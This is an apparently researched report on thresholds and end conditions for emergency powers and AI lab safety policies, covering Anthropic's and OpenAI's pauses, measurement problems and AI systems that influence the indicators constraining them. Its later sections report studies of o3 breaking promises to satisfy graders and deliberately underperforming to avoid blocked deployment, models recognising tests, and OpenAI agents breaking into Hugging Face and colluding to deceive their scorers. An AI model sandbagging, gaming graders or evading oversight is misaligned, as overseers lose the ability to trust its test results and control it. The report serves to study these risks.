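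The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress could therefore end the delay even if the danger stayed the same or grew. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it gives no rule for when.

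The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. The November declaration was about expected progress rather than a particular model, and Anthropic didn't classify Mythos 5.2 as highly capable, so the declaration by itself may not have triggered the requirement.

The pace of progress, unlike ability, can fall again. The policy sets no waiting period and no lower level at which the threshold stops being met. If next year's estimate were 1.6, Anthropic could keep the extra safeguards, drop them or decide that the original finding had been wrong. Because estimates for the same year range from 1.1 to 2.9, the figure could cross 2 repeatedly without any real change, a problem that hysteresis solves.

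### Saturated tests, late evidence and redactions

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, and it then no longer measures progress. Suppose a model that answers 50 percent of 200 questions correctly improves enough to halve its odds of failing. Its score rises to 67 percent, a difference more than three times the margin of random error. The same improvement raises a model's score from 97 percent to 98.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

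Developers then have to rely on other evidence. By February 2026 most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, and its finding that automated research posed very little risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had answered that the model could not do their work, up to 17 percent of similar staff might have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

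Evidence about pace also arrives late. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, the average over the past twelve months is only 1.5 times the old pace after six months and takes a full year to reach 2. A shorter period would react faster but might contain only two or three models. Outsiders wait longer still, because they see only the models that a company releases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

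Anthropic's definition deals with the delay by letting the company act on what it expects, which makes sense because a warning is of little use after the event. Anthropic wrote in August that it regarded a doubling as an early warning and was more concerned about a scaleup of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ within a year. On the ninefold baseline, that would be roughly 3 to 10 times the normal pace, and the low end isn't far above a doubling. But nobody outside the company can check its expectations the way The Vindicator checked Ohio's case rate.

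METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, as it was entitled to do. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which the company based its declaration five days later. Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

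Withholding the details is justified, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research would add to the danger the threshold is meant to detect, though it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and had final say over what METR could publish. Epidemic thresholds don't have this problem, because publishing a case count doesn't spread the disease.

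### OpenAI's Critical level and its pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes levels of dangerous ability in words. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many."

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model at a Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. This is a kind of end condition, but OpenAI could meet it by finishing a document. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep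 its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These promises make the clause stricter than Anthropic's exit clause for losing its lead, which depends only on Anthropic's belief about its position.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Much other work on Astra and cybersecurity would stay paused until it met a tougher security standard. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to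 Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

Axios also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The timing fits the pattern critics fear. In OpenAI's favor, most of the framework dated from 2023, before anyone had tested a model like Astra, and the changes it announced in August added monitoring and introduced safeguards earlier. OpenAI also reported the crossing under the old definition before finishing the new one.

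OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and this time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

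The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes what had changed: training without live internet access, constant attempts by its strongest models to break the containment, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders could in principle test the 35-second figure. But OpenAI had not announced beforehand that reaching it, or a set number of failed escape attempts, would end the pause. It resumed training when it was confident enough in its safeguards. That may have been the right decision, and OpenAI gave up eleven days of work at the frontier, but nobody could have predicted the end date from a published rule or shown that the company had broken one.

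### Fixed waits and the bills in Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a simpler end condition, a legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. The wait ends without any measurement, so a developer can't shorten it by adjusting a test.

A 90-day wait is close to what a serious inspection takes. METR spent 78 days on its visit to Anthropic and published its findings a week later, so 60 days would have been too short and 90 barely enough. If progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a 90-day wait holds back what was once six months of progress, and if it is ten times as fast, two and a half years. A company would therefore resist the wait most when progress was fastest, which is also when inspectors would most need the time.

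Starting the wait still requires a measurement, because somebody has to decide whether a model is "much stronger". If that meant a gain of 8 points on an index, a developer could build two models that each gained 4 and never have to wait. The wait also ends after 90 days whatever the inspectors have found, so the proposal also needs another part of Amodei's plan, a government power to block risky training.

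Three major proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* mentions no figure at which a block would have to end. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the restriction on each model would end when the regulator approved it. This puts the burden on the developer rather than on the government, which bears it under a power to block.

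The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would need a number much like Anthropic's, and the regulator would face the same difficulty. If the limit were twice the old pace, Anthropic would be under it by METR's estimates of 1.4 and 1.9 times the old pace, but over it by several equally reasonable analyses. A developer facing a penalty would argue for a baseline that put it under the limit.

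### Whether developers change thresholds that bind

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically under the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But he thinks a commitment should hold even when the company has come to think it silly, and that changing one because of a pending event should require much stronger reasons than it does now.

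Some evidence supports him. In 2024 Anthropic changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a checkpoint, because it no longer thought these abilities required its next level of safeguards. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it put the standard into effect for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many people misusing the model and that a few insiders added little to it. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier.

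The largest change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy had tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with public goals, regular risk reports and the conditional delays. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

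Anthropic replies that one company's pause may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but it explains less about the other changes, since a rival's progress doesn't affect whether insiders can steal a model. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, in which case none has to stop.

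In the second half of 2026, both companies admitted to crossing important thresholds, which counts against the simplest version of Mowshowitz's prediction. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and Anthropic declared its doubling without first moving the threshold out of reach. But under Anthropic's policy of 2023 to 2025, crossing a threshold could have forced a pause. By November 2026, crossing one led to more monitoring, research and reports, so Anthropic had much less to lose by admitting it.

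A threshold that binds every developer would address the argument about rivals. OpenAI proposed one in a company post, summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At each level of ability, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It did not specify the level at which the check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass.

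## Indicators that the AI system itself affects

An AI system, like officials, hospitals and AI companies, can affect a number that constrains it. If a government gives an AI system emergency powers that lapse when an indicator recovers, the system may change the quantity that the indicator measures, produce the measurement, or be what is measured. In each case, the indicator can mislead even if the system isn't trying to keep or lose its powers.

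### When the system changes the quantity

A hospital has 100 beds and admits 19 patients a day, who stay an average of 5.0 days. The average number of full beds equals daily admissions times the average stay, so occupancy is 95 percent. The health ministry declares an emergency and lets an AI system run admissions and discharges until occupancy falls to 85 percent. The system orders tests earlier and books transport home in advance, which cuts the average stay to 4.4 days. Occupancy starts falling toward 83.6 percent (19 × 4.4), and the system's authority ends when it reaches 85 percent. But 19 patients still arrive every day, so once the hospital returns to its old routine, the average stay rises to 5.0 days again and occupancy returns to 95 percent.

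Nobody has gamed anything here, since patients really did leave sooner and the beds really were free. The rule failed because it compared the threshold with the wrong number. The ministry wanted to know whether the hospital could cope alone, and that depends on the counterfactual level, the occupancy it would have without the system:

counterfactual occupancy = observed occupancy × (stay without the system / stay with it) = 83.6% × 5.0/4.4 = 95%.

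A waiting period doesn't help. If the system stayed in charge during the wait, occupancy would remain at 83.6 percent and meet the end condition however long the wait was. A lower threshold helps only if the ministry sets it correctly. Without the system, the hospital can admit at most 17 patients a day without exceeding 85 percent occupancy. With the system running, 17 patients a day results in 74.8 percent occupancy, so the threshold should be 74.8 percent.

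Hysteresis makes the mistake repeat. Suppose the ministry restores the system's authority whenever occupancy climbs back to 90 percent, and every patient is equally likely to leave on any given day. The system then runs the hospital for about 6.7 days, the staff run it for about 3.5, and the cycle starts again. Although the emergency ends in every cycle, the system is in charge about two thirds of the time.

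The original 85 percent rule can also keep the system in charge indefinitely. Suppose the wave passes and emergency admissions fall to 16 a day. Without the system, occupancy would be 80 percent and the emergency would be over. But the system sensibly fills the empty beds with four postponed operations a day. That brings admissions to 20 a day, and with an average stay of 4.4 days, occupancy remains at 88 percent.

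These calculations depend on how long patients would stay without the system, and the old figure of 5.0 days goes out of date. Staff may keep some of their new habits, so that stays rise only to 4.7 days and occupancy to 89.3 percent. Or the people who used to plan discharges may have left, in which case stays might lengthen to 5.3 days and the hospital would need 101 beds. A short trial without the system would give a current figure, but wards would be fuller during the trial.

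Asking the staff is a poor substitute. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. The misjudgment is still relevant because the developers were in effect estimating a counterfactual level, their own speed without AI, and were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

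Medical records can also hide how high a patient's risk would have been without treatment. In data that Caruana and colleagues studied in 2015, patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that giving these patients less care because of that prediction would harm them. Conversely, an epidemic forecast can prompt drastic public health action and later look mistaken largely because people acted on it, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes.

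Prediction systems in ordinary use change the outcomes they track. That this could cause an emergency power to lapse at the wrong time is an inference, and the hospital example is invented.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. In its opening example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

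Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data that appear once people act on that model, and ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) for its error on a case *Z*. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

- A *performatively stable* model, *θ*ˢ, has the lowest average error of any model on data from *D*(*θ*ˢ), the data that it has itself brought about.
- A *performatively optimal* model, *θ*ᵒ, has the lowest average error when each candidate *θ* faces the data from its own *D*(*θ*).

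The stable model is the candidate that performs best on a fixed set of data. The data used to choose the optimal model change with each candidate, so a candidate can perform best by making the world easier to predict.

A biased coin shows the difference. Each case has a feature *X*, either +1 or −1. The model's predicted chance of heads is 1/2 + *θX*, and the true chance is 1/2 + *μX* + *εθX*, where *μ* is the real effect of the feature and *ε* is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Under squared error, *θ*ˢ = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and *θ*ᵒ = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, the results for cases with *X* = +1 are as follows.

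| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect (*θ* = 0.20) | 70% | 74% |
| Stable (*θ* = 0.25) | 75% | 75% |
| Optimal (*θ* = 0.33) | 83% | 77% |

The stable forecast exactly matches the chance of heads that results from it. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads, but its squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the outcome of the toss more certain. A system that is rewarded for accuracy can therefore gain by changing events. If the forecast had no influence, heads would come up 70 percent of the time, and neither the stable nor the optimal model gives that figure.

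*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that cannot be refuted by the data it brings about. This is reassuring only for someone who plans to keep the predictor. Suppose the ministry trains a planning model on the hospital's records from a year under the AI system. The records show that patients stay 4.4 days, so the model forecasts 83.6 percent occupancy. The forecast is right every day until the authority lapses, after which it is off by 11 beds.

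Retraining on fresh data often leads to a stable model. In the coin example, a forecaster who starts at 70 percent and keeps updating moves to 74, then 74.8, and soon reaches 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the error function is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and if a small change in the model changes the data only a little. If any of these requirements is not met, retraining may never settle, as with the hospital that swings between 85 and 90 percent occupancy. An end condition violates the last requirement, because a move from 85.1 to 84.9 percent occupancy removes the whole system at once.

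A process that does settle may settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any margin, and another in which the usual methods converge on the model with the highest error. A ministry that adjusts its threshold every month until the figures stop moving may still end up with a bad one.

### When the system gains by moving the indicator

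In the hospital example, the system changed occupancy as a by-product of doing its job. A system may also receive more reward for changing the indicator, depending on how its designers connect the reward to the end condition.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws decision problems as diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. In the paper's terms, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more reward. The diagram alone is enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible, because it is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the agent's reward.

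Writing an end condition adds an arrow to the diagram, from the indicator to the system's authority. Suppose the hospital system earns a point for every patient it places in a bed promptly. Discharges affect occupancy, and occupancy now determines whether the system stays in charge and keeps earning points. It would earn the most points if occupancy stayed just above 85 percent indefinitely. If the ministry instead offers a large reward for ending the emergency, the system gains by sending people home too soon. The diagram is the same in both cases. It shows where an incentive is possible but, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show how strong the incentive is.

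They also show how a designer can cut the path. In their example, a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, so it has an incentive to change users' opinions to make their clicks more predictable. If it is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, changing opinions no longer increases its reward. The hospital's designers could similarly score each discharge by its expected effect on the patient, estimated from records that predate the emergency, and ignore what happens to occupancy afterward. This would remove the incentive but not the side effect, because stays would still fall to 4.4 days and the authority would still lapse too early.

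Designers sometimes rely on a system being too short-sighted to pursue an incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this in very small simulated environments. In one, a learner played a game against its own previous move. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. Its objective counted only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated. With ordinary training, it mostly didn't. They then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward.

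A supplier of hospital software could accidentally select for versions that prolong an emergency. It might train each version to place current patients well, then every quarter keep the versions that placed the most patients in total. A version that happened to hold occupancy at 86 percent, too high for the emergency to end, would stay in charge longer, place more patients and therefore be more likely to be kept.

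As one remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. One simple algorithm also cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs with no outer loop. These experiments establish that such incentives can appear in a learner its designers thought was short-sighted, but toy environments can't show how often that happens in full-sized commercial systems.

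### When the system produces the measurement

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. The crime officers find on those patrols is then added to the records. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated Oakland police using PredPol, a program that Los Angeles police had adopted, to look for drug crime. They compared the areas it selected with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. In the simulation, the program kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

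*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains these loops with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two areas. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely in the long run. If officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

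The busier area's share of patrols grows very slowly, however. If the two areas start even and luck is ignored, the number of balls for the busier area has to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before that area gets nine tenths of the patrols. Over any realistic period, old records and early luck affect the split of patrols far more than a difference of one percentage point does.

The effect is much faster when the gap is wider and old records fade. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn for 1,000 simulated days with figures for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols but ended up with all of them. Crimes reported by residents reduce the error, because those reports come in regardless of where officers are. If they get half the weight, the formula in the paper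 gives the busier area about 60 percent of patrols.

The proposed correction is to discard crime records in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in area A and the rest in area B, the department drops 90 percent of the crimes they find in A and 10 percent of those in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal records. Statisticians get a similar result by giving each record a weight that shrinks as patrols increase. With the correction, the urn converged to the true shares, and PredPol's predictions in simulation were noisy but stayed around the right ratio.

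When patrols are split 90–10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the correction keeps only 18 percent of the incidents officers find. It also assumes that officers who visit an area find crime at the true rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call generous to the software. If officers never visit an area, there are no records from it to correct.

An end condition adds a second problem, because the total now matters as well as the split. Suppose an AI system gets emergency power to search networks for intruders, and the power lapses when the system finds fewer than 15 intrusions in a week. Each week there are 30 intrusions on company networks and 10 on hospital networks. The share of intrusions the system finds on each type of network equals the share of its time it spends there.

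| Time on company networks | Time on hospital networks | Intrusions found | Does the power lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30 | No |
| 50% | 50% | 20 | No |
| 0% | 100% | 10 | Yes |

The real number is 40 throughout. A system that searches where it has found the most before will spend more of its time on the company networks, so its count rises from 20 to 30 while the danger stays the same. With an even split, dividing each count by the share of search time that produced it recovers the true total (15/0.5 + 5/0.5 = 40). This doesn't work for the top or bottom row, where one kind of network gets no searches.

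Police forces have used software that steers its own data collection. The evidence for the runaway loop comes from the urn model and from simulations with Oakland data, and the loop's effect on an emergency power is an inference. German hospitals seem to have reported their bed counts honestly even when money depended on them, but this is evidence about busy managers, not about software that learns from the counts.

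### When the system is the thing measured

A government might assign an AI model to monitor other AI agents, including copies of the same model, until tests show that the agents break their rules in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The model's own behavior during testing then affects how long the arrangement lasts. The test is reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

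Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can weaken this assumption. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model may learn to satisfy the grader instead of the people it works for. The difference is hard to see because the grader usually rewards what those people want. To separate the two, the researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

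Each copy then received a coding task that it needed a certain tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

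If a rule lifted restrictions once a model broke fewer than 10 percent of its promises, the late version would either pass narrowly or fail by a wide margin, depending on what it had learned about its grader.

The same trend appeared even in harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left out the grader, the gap changed relatively little over the training run. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later versions just absorb documents better. Models that had already learned to cheat on coding tests also leaned further toward the grader. On one coding-style choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

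The evidence on change over time comes from a single training run that included no safety training, and mostly from short tasks. Training a model on false documents may also change it in unintended ways. The 87 percent figure comes from intermediate versions of o3, not from any product people have used.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A model can behave better for graders only if it can tell when it is being graded. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger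 models.

Some of a model's ability to recognize tests seems to come from ordinary text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that separates tests from real use in six open-weight models. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish every training stage, the signal was present before the models learned to follow instructions. Developers therefore can't expect to prevent test recognition just by leaving it out of later training.

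A model can distort test results even if it recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose it correctly identifies 80 percent of tests and mistakes 20 percent of real uses for tests, a score of about 0.88. It breaks a rule in 10 percent of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. Testers would then measure a violation rate of 2 percent, while the rate in real use would be 8 percent. With the measured rate, the agents in the example above would meet their 5 percent condition.

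Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is more mixed than evidence that they can recognize one. Li and colleagues measured only recognition, and they asked the models directly, which may prompt recognition that would not otherwise occur. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated awareness of a test has limited effect on its behavior. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found in 2025 that compliance differed by more than 1 percent between the two contexts in only five of 25 models.

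*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of them. The same paper warns that counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about tests may make models act more safely even when they never mention one. Studies that rely on stated awareness, like that of Knecht and colleagues, could miss this effect.

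*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to an end condition. In a question-and-answer test, o3 learned that a score above a stated threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the same threshold would block it. As training progressed, the model reasoned more about being in a test, but only in the version where a high score would block deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8 percent of runs, up from 1.7 percent at a late stage of training.

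That would be enough to pull a model's average below a nearby threshold. If a model that can score 88 percent scores 40 percent in those runs, its average falls to 82.8 percent, below a threshold such as the 85 percent that Anthropic uses for one of its tests.

Evaluators can look for signs of strategic underperformance in a model's written reasoning. In 2025, METR used an AI reviewer to read GPT-5's reasoning, asked OpenAI a list of questions about how it had trained the model, and concluded that such behavior was unlikely. This method works only as long as models write such thoughts down. In another of OpenAI's tests, which gave o3 a reason to falsify records, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 percent of runs late in training to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest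 or had stopped writing down what it took into account.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also worked together to deceive the software that scored them, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

During evaluations, a released model has recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. The claim that a model would shift its score to keep or end an emergency power is an inference from those results. The evidence from ordinary use is thin. OpenAI sampled real traffic and confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01 percent of its staff's coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show in any of these cases that it knew it was in real use. If a service gave a billion replies a day, 0.03 percent would be 300,000, though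 most of that reasoning may not affect what the model does.

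## Ways to make an end condition harder to game

Remedies for gaming either take control of the number away from the people or systems bound by the end condition, or reduce what they gain by changing it. Governments have used many of these remedies, but researchers have tested very few for their effect on gaming.

| Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Automated monitors | Tested on air pollution in 123 Chinese cities |
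| Random-sample surveys | Used in England, but not to trigger a reopening |
| Several indicators at once | Widely used, effect on gaming unmeasured |
| Secret indicators | Theory, plus one case in California with a different purpose |
| Frozen definitions | Mostly a proposal |
| Audits and penalties | Used, with evidence from single cases |
| Backstop dates | Widely used, often renewed |
| Rules that prompt a decision | Used, never compared with automatic rules |
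| Trials without the AI system | A proposal |

### Random-sample surveys

A random-sample survey tests people chosen at random, whether or not they feel ill, so a health office can't lower the result by turning patients away from its test sites. England had two such surveys during the pandemic.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran one survey across the United Kingdom. It began in April 2020 with households that had answered earlier ONS surveys, and from August it wrote to addresses chosen at random from a nearly complete list. Participants gave swabs weekly for a month and then monthly, in return for vouchers. In the year to March 2022, ONS analyzed about 390,300 swabs a month. The other survey, REACT-1, posted swab kits to randomly chosen patients of England's health service in 19 rounds from May 2020 to March 2022.

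Eales, Haw and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months*, used REACT-1 to estimate what share of infections England's ordinary testing had found. It was 28.3 percent from May to December 2020, 57.6 percent in the first half of 2021 and 33.8 percent from September 2021 to March 2022. A threshold of 50 reported cases would therefore have meant about 177 infections in the first period, 87 in the second and 148 in the third. The rule would have become twice as strict and then loosened again without anyone touching it. (The estimates assume that swabs always miss the same share of infections and that people test positive for the same length of time, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.)

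The main weakness of both surveys is that most people ignored the invitation. Only 13 percent of the households that ONS approached from August 2020 signed up. Sturgis, in *External review by Patrick Sturgis*, which he wrote for the statistics regulator, gives the resulting error as

bias ≈ *σ*/*p*,

where *p* is the response rate and *σ* is the covariance between being infected and responding. Suppose 2 percent of people are infected, and 10 percent of them respond, compared with 13 percent of everyone else. The survey then shows 1.5 percent. If the true share halves to 1 percent, the survey shows 0.8 percent. The level is about a quarter too low both times, but the fall is about right. Sturgis likewise expected the survey to measure change better than level, which favors end conditions based on a trend.

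In *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, Atchison, Gilby and colleagues (2025) thought REACT-1 had probably underestimated infection because it reached too few people from the groups with the most cases. A £30 voucher raised the response rate among people aged 18 to 22 from 3.4 to 18.2 percent.

The ONS survey cost £988.5 million, according to ONS's *FOI Ref*, or about £90 per swab for 11 million swabs, including blood tests and all other costs. It was still too small to guide local decisions. If spread evenly, it would have taken about 130 swabs a week in a county of 100,000 people, and about one would have been positive if 1 percent of the population was infected. Sturgis saw no way to save much money without losing quality. He also rejected a cheaper plan to estimate infections from hospital tests, because the ratio of patients to infections changes and only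 the survey could detect the change.

A government that pays for an infection survey could close it to hide a rise, unless the law guaranteed the survey's funding for as long as the emergency powers lasted. In March 2023, UKHSA's *COVID-19 Infection Survey participants thanked for ‘huge contribution’ to pandemic response* announced that the survey would pause while the health agency reviewed whether its monitoring was proportionate and cost-effective. The Independent reported that the last regular estimate showed infections in England rising from 1.3 to 1.5 million in a week. This wasn't gaming, because vaccines had made the survey less necessary by then and England had no restrictions left to end.

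England's surveys were also never tested under the pressure that a numerical end condition creates. The country's main criterion for lifting restrictions in 2021, quoted by Eales and colleagues, set no number and required that infections not risk "unsustainable pressure" on the health service.

### Automated monitors

The best evidence for any remedy comes from air pollution monitoring in China. City leaders' careers depended partly on pollution figures that their own environmental bureaus collected and sent to Beijing without checks. Between 2012 and 2014, the central government connected monitoring stations to a network that sends it hourly readings and raises an alert when readings from neighboring stations conflict.

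*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the change. Reported PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter. The average afterward was 99.5, so cities had apparently been leaving out about a third of the pollution. Satellite readings stayed level, so real pollution hadn't jumped, and the PM10 instruments hadn't changed. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected a city's score, rose by only 6 percent. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant jump.

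The network was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan, but most of that was for new instruments to measure other pollutants. Connecting existing equipment is presumably much cheaper.

Greenstone and colleagues also found no bunching at the official cut-offs after automation. This is weaker evidence against cheating than it seems, because in 2013 the government had stopped counting days below a cut-off and started judging cities by their annual averages, so a city that wanted to cheat had no reason to aim just below a cut-off. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, argue that misreporting continued in another form. In five cities between 2015 and 2017, official readings fell unusually far below those of American embassy and consulate monitors more often than chance would explain, mainly when the air was bad. But the official and American monitors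 stood in different places, which may matter more on dirty days.

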